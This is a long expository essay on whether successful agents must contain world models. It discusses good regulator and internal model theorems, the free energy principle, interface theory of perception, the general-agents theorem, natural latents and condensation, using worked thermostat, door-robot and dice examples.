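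A thermostat shows how the regulating set provides beliefs. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and nothing at 20. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. All four are good if the observer wants the room between 19 and 21 degrees, so they form a regulating set.

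In each state, the thermostat believes that the temperature is one of those paired with that state in the regulating set. When the heater is on, it believes the temperature is 19 or 20, and when the heater is off, it believes the temperature is 20 or 21. These beliefs update sensibly. If the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A "warm" report leaves only 21, and the thermostat moves to its "off" state, where its belief includes 21. If there is no report, a perfect reasoner would know that the temperature is exactly 20, but the thermostat stays in its "on" state and still believes the temperature is 19 or 20. The theorem allows an agent to forget information in this way, but not to rule out a temperature that its evidence leaves open.

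Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator with a given regulating set if and only if the beliefs that come from that set update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. They assume discrete steps and no chance, but little else beyond the definition of regulation. The agent doesn't need to see its whole environment.

This generality makes the model depend partly on the observer, who has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. Suppose another observer looks at the same thermostat but accepts any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees. The largest regulating set then has eight combinations, and this observer would say that the thermostat with its heater on believes the temperature is between 18 and 21.

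The theorem also applies to environments other than the real one. If an agent could regulate an environment, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model of it, even if the agent has never been there.

Some of these models are also trivial. A doorstop does its job with only one state, so it counts as a good regulator with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this but don't think anyone has to take the doorstop's belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Most systems in artificial life fall between the two, and the theorem does not measure where each one falls.

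### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result called the *internal model principle*. Roughly, a controller that can cancel a disturbance must contain a model of whatever causes it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out exactly what one abstract version of the principle assumes in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. This version involves an environment that causes disturbances, a controller, and a *plant*, the thing under control.

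Suppose a door opens and shuts on a fixed ten-second cycle, and a small circuit drives a trolley back and forth through the doorway. The door's timer is the environment, the trolley is the plant, and the circuit is the controller.

| Assumption | In the example |
|---|---|
| The environment runs by itself, and the controller observes the plant | The timer ignores the trolley, and the circuit senses only the trolley |
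| Wherever the system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there | The trolley eventually stops hitting the door for good |
| In the target states, the controller's changes don't depend on the plant | Once in step with the door, the circuit runs like a clock |
| In the target states, the environment's state determines everything else | The timer's position fixes where the trolley is and what state the circuit is in |

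The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Here, a model is a mapping from the system's states to the controller's states that still holds after both have moved forward one step. The more familiar conclusion that the controller models the environment requires the fourth assumption.

Baltieri and colleagues regard the third and fourth assumptions as strong. A controller that has to handle noise must keep responding to the plant, which violates the third, and they find the fourth hard to motivate in practice. The mapping is also part of the designer's description of the system, not a component of the controller.

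They then prove that every model of this kind provides a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs. For example, when the circuit's clock is at three seconds, the circuit believes that the system is in one of the states in which the clock would be at three seconds. These beliefs are unusual because no possibility belongs to more than one of them, and because they change without using any observations, much as someone might follow a door's timetable by looking only at a watch.

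The engineer Murray Wonham called the environment in this theory a "convenient fiction" for specifying which disturbances a controller has to handle. The belief interpretation supports this description, since the environment has to satisfy only the consistency condition. If the door's motor fails while the circuit keeps running, the circuit's beliefs about the door will still update consistently, but they will be false. The principle therefore doesn't show that the world contains what the model describes.

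### The dispute over the free energy principle

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. It describes living things as minimizing variational free energy, an upper bound on the log loss of their sensory inputs under some model. Describing them this way makes them look as if they are inferring the causes of what they sense.

The theory relies on *Markov blankets*. In statistics, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that screens it off from everything else, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the variable from the rest. For example, the readings the door robot has received screen off its counter from the door, because someone who knows every reading can calculate the counter without knowing whether the door is open.

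Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers confuse two uses of the Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning about variables in a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They likewise distinguish *inference with a model*, in which a scientist uses a model to study a system, from *inference within a model*, in which the system itself has the boundary and draws the inferences. Only inference within a model could show where a mind ends, and they argue that it needs further philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify.

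The door robot supports this argument. Its engineer could draw the boundary at the sensor's lens, the cable or the memory chip, and each resulting diagram could have a blanket. The diagram alone doesn't show which boundary is the edge of the agent.

Some supporters of the principle make only a modest claim. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) accepts that an object can conform to the principle without literally performing inference, and calls the inference a "useful explanatory fiction". Friston makes a somewhat stronger claim in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, arguing that inference describes the brain's activity exactly at a suitable scale. He compares this to astronomy, where treating the moon as a sphere gives an exact description of its motion, although someone landing there would need to know about craters. Michael Kirchhoff replies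 in *Response to Karl Friston* that the moon's description is exact only in an idealized model where the moon moves through a vacuum.

Kirchhoff is nevertheless a realist. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2025) reject the assumption that a realist must take a model to be literally true. Replying to Bruineberg and colleagues, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff likewise argue that a Friston blanket can represent a real boundary even if no organism literally possesses a Markov blanket. Wu and Jiang (2026) develop this position into "Emergent Pattern Realism" in *Reclaiming Realism for Active Inference Models*. They argue that a model can capture a pattern that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, even if the model idealizes heavily and coexists with other models of the same system.

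Facchin (2022) argues in *There is no "inference within a model"* that nobody can develop a workable instrumentalist version of inference within a model. If the boundary is only a useful device, it is hard to see how the system could be drawing inferences behind it.

Realists have a good answer to the complaint about idealization, which is that an idealized description can still describe something real. A sphere and a detailed survey, for example, both approximate the moon's actual shape. But the door robot raises a different problem, because 94.1% and 69.2% are not obviously approximations to one degree of belief that the robot has. Realists about patterns have a stronger position here if they claim less. On every non-trivial interpretation in the table, the counter accumulates evidence and an "open" reading cancels a "closed" one. That pattern is really in the machine, though a particular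 degree of confidence may not be.

A commenter on Kirchhoff's reply also objects that idealization can't account for the meaning added to something physical when nerve cells are described as making inferences. A physicist who ignores friction is still describing only a ball and a track. The commenter is right that the mathematics doesn't supply the meaning, though a theory of content might.

The free energy principle also differs from Virgo and colleagues' theory in that its usual formulations derive the model from the long-run statistics of the system and its actual surroundings. This helps pick out one interpretation, but the agent's model then can't differ from its true environment. An observer who wants to say that an agent has the wrong model needs another way to choose the interpretation.

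### What would make one interpretation correct

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the best-known version of interpretationism, the view Lederman and Mahowald appealed to when discussing language models. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, and the stance is justified when it predicts the system's behaviour better than physics does. This test excludes the doorstop, because attributing beliefs to it doesn't help an observer predict anything that can't be predicted from its weight and shape. The test doesn't decide between the interpretations of the door robot, because they all predict the same movements.

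Dennett's view limits which beliefs an observer can read into a system. The 2025 paper on good regulators cites him in support of the idea that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, even though the observer chooses whether to use them.

Realists about internal representations think that particular states inside a system have their own contents, and that the system computes with those states. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea points out that nothing on this view guarantees that the representations fit together, since each can have its content separately, whereas an instrumentalist attributes beliefs and goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, which requires the beliefs and goals to be fairly coherent. Shea is not arguing for realism here, but he concludes that realists who want to explain what an agent is should also require mechanisms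 that keep its representations and goals from undermining one another.

Suppose a robot has two door counters, each with its own sensor. One steers the wheels and the other controls a warning light. The robot drives forward as if the door were open, while the warning light is on, indicating that the door is shut. A realist can say that the robot contains two conflicting representations of the door. An interpretation map gives the whole robot a single probability distribution, so an observer must either merge the two counters into one degree of belief, which fails to explain what either part does, or treat the robot as two machines. Such incoherence is common in people and could easily occur in a large trained network, which is a reason to examine the internals of such systems as well as their behaviour.

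An observer who looks inside can also rule out interpretations. Suppose the robot gets a second sensor, and an "open" reading from it raises the counter by 2. The second sensor must then count as stronger evidence than the first. If the first is 80% accurate, the second is 94.1% accurate, and if the first is 60% accurate, the second is 69.2% accurate. Adding the second sensor determines how the two accuracies are related, but not their values.

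Now suppose the robot also stores the number 0.8 and sounds an alarm if, over a long period, the share of readings that agree with its final verdict about the door falls well below that. Under the 60% interpretation, the alarm would go off when the sensor was working as the robot expected. An observer could still keep that interpretation by assuming the robot has a goal that makes false alarms worthwhile, but the 80% interpretation explains more of the machine with fewer special assumptions. A more complex agent usually has more parts that use its beliefs, so fewer simple interpretations fit it.

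Internal structure still can't establish that the hidden states are states of a door. That requires some connection between the interpretation and the world outside the machine. Virgo and colleagues allow that a designer's intentions or evolution might favour one interpretation, which is the basis for choosing one under a teleosemantic theory. If an engineer measured the sensor's accuracy at 80%, and set the robot to drive at *n* = 2 because crashes are ten times as bad as successes are good, we have a reason to prefer 94.1% to 69.2%. If the engineer only tried different settings until the robot stopped crashing, the robot's history would connect the counter to doors but wouldn't determine an exact degree of belief. There might then be no fact about whether the robot is 94.1% or 69.2% confident, although the robot would still be more confident at 3 than at 2, and wrong when the door is shut.

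The theory of interpretation maps assumes that the observer already has beliefs, so it can't explain how every belief gets its content without an endless series of observers, which Demski's theory avoids. It also assumes a machine whose states change in a definite way regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so an instrumentalist about the robot's beliefs can still be a realist about the robot.

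## Whether acting successfully requires an accurate model

Many different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain an agent's behaviour, so an observer can infer its beliefs more easily if they already know its goals. Jonathan Richens and colleagues use this idea in *General agents contain world models* to prove that if an agent is good at achieving a wide range of goals, an observer can learn how its environment works from its choices alone.

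The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the true state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that can permanently break a door.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these simple goals together or offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a competent robot looks for the engineer, so its choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed. A goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in its longest chain.

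The agent can fall short of the best possible agent's success rate by at most a fraction δ, called its *failure rate*. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to achieve it at least 48% of the time.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. If the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *d*, where *d* is more than 1, its choices determine an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

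√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For any failure rate below 1, this limit shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. So even an agent that often fails can reveal an accurate model, if its failure rate doesn't rise on very long goals.

### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose the door robot can see the door perfectly and pull it shut again, and a push opens a shut door 80% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two alternatives. It can flash its light and then open the door at most 7 times in 10 pushes, or it can beep and then open the door more than 7 times. The light and the beep only show which alternative the robot has chosen. The experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 7.

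| Number in the goal | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Beep |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Beep |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Flash |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Flash |

The robot switches from beeping to flashing at 8, so the experimenter estimates that a push works 80% of the time. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts one half from the switching number, which would give 75%.) The estimate matches the true rate exactly only by luck. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem allows an error of about 0.13 if the robot is perfect. With 100 pushes, the limit falls to 0.04.

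A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 would switch at the same number. At 8, the worse alternative is only about 60% as likely to succeed as the better one, so choosing it would break the robot's guarantee.

These goals are elaborate, since ten pushes can turn out in 1,024 different ways. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that choices between two series of outcomes are enough. Our robot would rather bet on seven openings in a row (a 21% chance) than on one failure (20%), but it would rather bet on one failure than on eight openings in a row (17%). Only a probability of opening between 79.7% and 81.2% is consistent with both choices.

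Rare events are harder to recover. If a door jams once in a thousand pushes, goals with 100 pushes allow an error of about 0.003, which is three times the probability of a jam, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned that the door can jam.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals got deeper. For the least experienced, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because deeper goals can't reveal what an agent hasn't learned. The algorithm worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because these agents planned with an explicit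 model, the experiment tested the recovery method, not whether an agent could manage without a model.

### What the recovered model shows

The theorem by Richens and colleagues proves more than the good regulator theorem, which even a doorstop satisfies. But it shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy it, although nothing in the table would look like a description of a door. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

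The method can also recover a false model. Suppose the robot believes that a push works only half the time, and chooses accordingly. It will switch from beeping to flashing at 5. The experimenter will recover a probability of 50%, which is a good estimate of the robot's belief but not of the door's behaviour. To know that the recovered model is true, the experimenter has to know that the robot does well in the real environment, and its choices alone don't show that.

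Some facts about the environment are irrelevant to the goals. If the light above a door always changes at the same moment as the door, the robot can achieve every goal without knowing which one controls the other. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the environment itself, such as someone disconnecting the light.

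The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all end immediately after their first action. Suppose a robot can push a door with its hand or its shoulder, and wants the door open at the next step. It needs to know which method works better, but not how well either works. If both work equally well, either choice is best, whether they succeed 5% of the time or 95%. An observer who sees only such choices cannot rule out that all actions work equally well, so the choices place no limit on any of the probabilities. Longer goals avoid this problem because the robot can first signal a bet and then perform the action it bet on.

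### Hidden states

The original door robot sees only noisy readings, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover it. They say it isn't clear what such an agent would have to learn about hidden features of its environment.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. But the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive.

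The lock example shows how much this assumes. In model A, a push never opens a locked door, and in model B, a push opens it 20% of the time, but both models give every series of readings the same probability. Suppose the robot has to bet on whether ten pushes against a locked door will open it at most once or more than once. It should bet on "at most once" if model A is true and "more than once" if model B is true, since the chance of more than one opening in model B is 62%. The robot can't learn from its readings which model is true, so if it bets correctly, either it was lucky or its designer gave it the answer. Cifuentes adds that if goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

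Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that when an agent can't see the whole state, it needs a memory that works like a belief to perform well on average. The memory has to distinguish situations that require clearly different predictions. The robot's counter is such a memory, because a robot that forgot its earlier readings would do worse.

An agent may not need to identify the hidden state, however. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that uncertainty does no harm if the same action is best in every state the agent considers possible. A robot that should fetch a key whether a door is latched or locked doesn't need to know which it is. But suppose it should push a latched door and fetch a key for a locked one, and either mistake wastes a minute. If the door is equally likely to be latched or locked, the robot will lose half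 a minute on average whichever action it chooses.

### Hoffman's interface theory

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution has given animals perceptions that differ from reality far more than this. His *interface theory of perception* compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be in different places on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. According to Hoffman, even space, time and physical objects belong to our interface. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that fitness depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world, so selection for fitness isn't selection for truth.

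*Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, by Hoffman, Singh and Mark, discusses simulations in which accurate perception dies out. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, by Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), describes how such simulations work. Creatures choose among 11 quantities of a resource but see each quantity only as red or green. In one example, the payoffs for quantities 1 to 11 are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The middle quantity is best, as it might be for a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs.

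| How the creature sees the quantities | Average payoff of red | Average payoff of green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 red, 7 to 11 green | 11 | 9.2 |
| 4 to 8 green, all others red | 4 | 17.6 |

The creature in the first row sees accurately in the sense these researchers use, because its colours preserve the order of the quantities. The creature in the second row can't tell too little from too much, but it gets far more from choosing green. Hoffman's simulations start with random ways of assigning colours. Creatures that gather more leave more offspring, which occasionally mutate. Perceptions like those in the second row took over.

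Smaller distortions can also be useful. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that is more likely to survive because it sees a predator as 20 feet away when it is 30 feet away. If the animal also sees 60 feet as 40, it can still tell which of two predators is closer, a kind of comparison that Hoffman's creature can't make.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

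*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), a preprint that Hoffman co-wrote, supports the theory with a theorem comparing two ways of choosing between sensations. In the preprint's example, an animal has to choose between a food that gives it sensation A and one that gives it sensation B.

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of sensation A | Chance of sensation B |
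|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 25% | 75% |

An agent using the "truth" strategy assumes that each sensation comes from its most probable source. It attributes A to food 2 and B to food 3, and chooses A because food 2 has the higher payoff. An agent using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all three foods, weighted by their probabilities given the sensation. The average is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, because B is more likely than A to come from the rare, rich food, so the agent chooses B.

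Prakash and colleagues then consider all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. They conclude that with *X* different sensations, the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction in a large population with a probability of at least (*X* − 3)/(*X* − 1). This minimum is one third for 4 sensations and 98% for 101.

The theorem is weaker evidence against accurate perception than its name suggests. Both strategies use the same correct probabilities, and the truth strategy loses because it discards all but the most probable food before choosing. An ordinary Bayesian with accurate beliefs would average the payoffs and choose B. Prakash and colleagues say they used this framework to compare the strategies on equal terms, and that they reject the idea that perception infers states of the objective world.

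They could argue that evolution needs to give the animal only the two averages, 5 and 6.6, not beliefs about food. But those averages would be wrong if the payoffs changed. If food 1 became worthless, the averages would be about 3.5 for A and 2.6 for B, so the animal should switch to A. To work this out, it would need to know how likely each food is given each sensation.

In reply to the objection about changing payoffs, Prakash and colleagues say that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so the fitness-only strategy still has the advantage. This is true if the animal recalculates its averages each time the payoffs change. It can do so in their model because they assume it already knows the payoffs, the starting probabilities and how the foods produce its sensations, which means it already has a fairly good model of its food.

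### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke and colleagues gave the simulated creatures more than one goal. A frog may need moderately salty water for its eggs but fresh water to find larvae to eat. If its perception only separates good egg-laying pools from bad ones, it cannot tell the freshest pools from the saltiest when it is hungry.

Each simulation had 1,000 creatures making 100 choices per generation, for 1,500 generations. A creature always knew the current payoffs and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it couldn't change which quantities looked red or green. Accurate perception became the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one set of payoffs, 12% with 5 sets, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

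Berke and colleagues needed so many sets of payoffs because they generated them at random, and many were similar. Two sets were enough when they represented very different goals. Accurate perception won every time when two sets overlapped by only about 10%, in 91% of simulations when they overlapped by half, and in only 10% when they were nearly identical.

With two colours, even the most successful creatures could only tell roughly the lower half of the quantities from the upper half. The result also depends on the creatures seeing in the same way whatever their goal. Otherwise, a hungry frog could use one interface and a frog laying eggs another. Berke and colleagues think human perception is largely fixed in this way. For example, in a visual illusion, one line can look longer than another even when we know they are the same length. They acknowledge that this is controversial. An engineer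 could also build a robot with a separate perceptual system for each task.

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether having multiple goals would make perception more accurate. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until someone had a mathematical model. Dalla Riva provides one in *Between Interface and Truth*. In this model, selection favours perceptions that preserve exactly the differences that matter for at least one of the animal's tasks, as far as its capacity allows.

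Suppose two equally common pools are equally good for eggs, but one has a food value of 8 and the other of 2. A frog that can't tell them apart does best to estimate a food value of 5 for both, and is always wrong by 3. This error does no harm if the frog only lays eggs, so selection will preserve the ability to tell the pools apart only if the frog also has to feed. The frog's perception can still lose differences that don't matter for any of its tasks, so it may be accurate about salt and leave out much else.

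*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, argues for a stronger conclusion about vision, that "fitness needs truth". Dalla Riva also discusses an objection by Barton Anderson that applies even when an animal cares about only one quantity. An animal that perceives only how good its salt level is can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less.

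Anderson's objection shows how Hoffman's results fit with those of Richens and colleagues. Hoffman's creatures choose among quantities that are already available, and each choice pays off immediately, so they resemble the agents with immediate goals that the general-agents theorem does not cover. An animal that has to correct its salt level over several steps needs to know how its actions change that level, and one that has many such tasks needs to know more. Distortion works well when goals are few, fixed and immediate, but an agent with varied, long-term goals benefits from learning how its environment works, though only in the respects that affect those goals.

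### Whether the argument undermines itself

In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman describes space, time, physical objects and causality as "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". Critics can object that this view undermines his argument. Biologists learned about evolution by observing animals and fossils, which are physical objects in space and time. If observing them gives no insight into reality, it is hard to see why we should believe his premise that natural selection shaped our perceptions.

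The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* states the theorem as a conditional: if perception involves inferring states of the objective world, then a strategy that makes no attempt to infer them does better. Hoffman could therefore reply that he is only borrowing his opponents' beliefs about evolution and perception to show that they conflict.

This reply protects the argument as a criticism of those opponents. But a conflict between two beliefs doesn't show which one is false, so Hoffman still has to rely on evolution to conclude that perception hides reality. He could rely only on the abstract mathematics of selection, which applies to anything that makes varying copies of itself, but we know that we descend from such things only because people have observed living things. The objection has little force against a milder theory that perception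 distorts some quantities, since that leaves most of biology intact.

### What an accurate structure is about

Like the theorems about ideal learners, both sides' results start from a true environment that a theorist has specified, so they assume the independence claim. Even if interface theory is correct, the world could exist independently of us and be very different from how it looks.

The results bear more directly on what an agent's beliefs are about, but they don't settle the question. Dalla Riva proves that swapping the labels on an animal's perceptions never changes how well it performs, so a frog could see salty pools as red or as green and do equally well. In the general-agents theorem, the state names come from the goals the experimenter sets. A robot that bets correctly on a door that opens 80% of the time would make the same bets on a simulated door with the same odds, so the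 recovered probability doesn't show which door the robot's model is about.

These results are useful to teleosemantics because they help show what selection or training would optimize a state to track. In a frog that only lays eggs, the state might track whether a pool is good for eggs, while in a frog with many tasks it might track how salty the pool is. Hoffman rejects both readings in a reply to a critic in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), where he says that perceptions accurately represent neither fitness nor objective features of the world. If so, the frog's perceptions could be about the pools and always wrong, or about nothing at all. The simulations can't show which, because the frog would choose the same pools either way.

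## Whether different agents arrive at the same concepts

An agent can make the same successful choices whether its beliefs are about a real door or a simulated one, so its success alone doesn't show what its beliefs are about. Comparing several agents might help. If agents with very different designs all had to posit the same latent variables to explain their observations, those variables would seem to reflect the world more than the agents. This argument is attractive because an engineer can make it by comparing the agents with one another, without needing a view of the world that is independent of every agent.

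The argument needs a reason why the world would force different agents to arrive at the same concepts, and evidence that they do. Two mathematical theories, natural latents and condensation, are attempts to provide the reason. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of neural networks.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they might observe. They may still explain their observations with different latent variables, as models A and B of the lock did. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

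Suppose the observations are divided into two parts. A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once you know its value. It is *redundant* if you could work out its value from either part alone. A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the exact state of one chunk doesn't help you predict the state of a distant one.

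The door robot shows how a variable can meet one condition and fail the other. The door's state mediates between two sensor readings, because the sensor's errors are independent. But it isn't redundant, because a single reading is wrong one time in five. If we instead divide 50 readings into two batches of 25, the majority in a batch is wrong only about 4 times in 10,000, so either batch is almost enough to tell whether the door is open. The door's state is therefore very nearly a natural latent across the two batches.

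Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. When the conditions hold exactly, the argument is short. Given the value of Bob's mediating variable, the two parts of the observations are independent, so anything you calculate from one part is independent of anything you calculate from the other. But you can calculate Alice's redundant variable from either part, and the two results always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they don't vary, so once you know Bob's variable, Alice's can have only one value.

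The converse is also true. Bob could use either the whole first part or the whole second part of the observations as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. If Bob's variable determines Alice's no matter which mediator he chooses, then each part alone must determine hers, so hers must be redundant.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. In their example, Carol starts out treating every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, meaning that they are independent given the bias, but each batch determines the bias only to within about 0.03.

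Carol notes whether heads or tails had the majority in the first batch. She could usually have worked this out from the second batch instead. The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most twice this uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04.

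Suppose Bob doesn't think about biases at all and only counts the heads in the first batch to predict the second. His count also mediates between the batches, and anyone who knows it can work out Carol's majority exactly and the bias to within about 0.03. The two of them don't have to agree on anything finer, such as whether the bias is 0.612 or 0.613.

Many observations, such as two single readings of the door sensor, have no useful natural latent. Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of agents to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits an agent that can pass on only a little information at a time. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits an agent that can't rely on any single input. Their expectation is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

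### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a world model contains many variables, with different ones relevant to different observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers whole systems of variables. Eisenstat (2026) offers it in *Concepts, information, and objectivity* as an explanation of why neural networks learn representations that partly match one another and human concepts.

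*Condensation*, Demski's 2025 review of the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to keep the pile small. Suppose one notebook covers fluid mechanics, another covers population dynamics, and both contain the same differential equations. If those equations are moved to a separate notebook with both tags, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets them only once.

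In the theory, the answers are *given variables* and the notebooks are latent variables. A notebook's tags are its *contribution set*, the given variables it helps to reconstruct.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin picks animals or tools as the topic of three words. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability in both cases. The three words contain 4 bits of information, 1 for the topic and 1 for each word.

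| What to store | Bits to read for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word in full (2 bits each) | 4 |
| The topic, tagged with all three words, and 1 bit for each word | 3 |
| The topic, tagged only with words 2 and 3, 1 bit for each of those words, and word 1 in full | 4 |

Words 1 and 2 together contain 3 bits, so no arrangement could do better than the middle row. That arrangement also achieves the minimum for every other set of words, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. The topic is also a natural latent, since you can learn it from any one word and the words are independent once you know it.

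Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* compares two systems of latent variables for the same given variables. Any latent variable can be grouped with all those whose contribution sets contain its own. In Kirchner's example, one such group could be the bit for word 1 and the topic. If both systems are perfect condensations, each group contains exactly the same information as the corresponding group in the other system, although the two may divide it up differently.

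If the two systems are only nearly perfect, the theorem limits how much uncertainty remains about variables in one system after you learn a suitable group of variables in the other. The limit is low if the given variables reveal the latent ones well and the latent variables account for nearly all the dependence among the given variables.

Dice are a favourable case. Suppose someone draws 20 loaded dice from a bag and rolls every pair of them a thousand times. An observer sees each total and which two dice produced it, but not how either die landed. The useful latent variables are the 20 biases, and each contributes to all the totals that involve its die. Any two dice share only one in nineteen of their totals, so their contribution sets are clearly different, and there are plenty of totals for working out each bias. Two agents that organize these totals well should therefore have variables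 for the biases that match one to one. If two of the dice were only ever rolled together, their biases would count as a single variable under the theory.

Different agents are less likely to arrive at the same concepts when they model a random walk. Suppose a counter moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps. One agent might store the counter's position at step 500, then its positions halfway through each half, and so on. This is a sensible way to organize the walk, because the earlier and later positions are independent once you know the position at step 500. But another agent could just as sensibly start from step 400 and divide the remaining parts at other points. The position at step 500 might then be a minor detail in its system.

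The second agent's other variables would still nearly determine the position halfway, at step 500. If it has stored a position of 10 at step 498 and 12 at step 502, the position at step 500 must have been 10 or 12. So estimating one agent's variable takes a few of the other's, and some uncertainty remains. It is not known whether a closer match is possible. Both agents have good models of the same walk, so an agent can model it well without the concept "the position halfway".

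Ordinary objects may be more like the walk than the dice. If you can't see the part of a picture that contains a large branch, you don't know the tree's overall shape very well either, so it is unclear how much of the information belongs to a variable for the tree and how much to one for the branch. Demski adds that some data has no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

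### What the agents must already share

Both theories assume a lot of agreement at the start. Demski explains in *Condensation & Relevance* that both derive shared concepts from the assumption that the agents' given variables already correspond. These variables might be the readings of scientific instruments. The agents have to recognize the same variables, but they don't have to be able to observe all of them directly.

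The choice of given variables can decide which concepts count as natural. Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which you could work out from any of several small patches. Another agent might divide the same picture into its red, green and blue components. You can't tell a red bicycle from a yellow one by the red component alone, because both are bright in red. The colour is therefore redundant across the patches but not across the components.

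Kirchner ran into this problem with real text. He treated word positions as the given variables and looked for concepts that small language models shared across positions. He found some in the openings of children's stories, where phrases such as "once upon a time" usually occur in the same place. He found almost none in random passages from the web. Kirchner points out that ordinary text may still have shared concepts, since phrases or clauses might have been better given variables. He hasn't yet tested the objectivity theorem's prediction that two networks that organize their data well end up with the same concepts.

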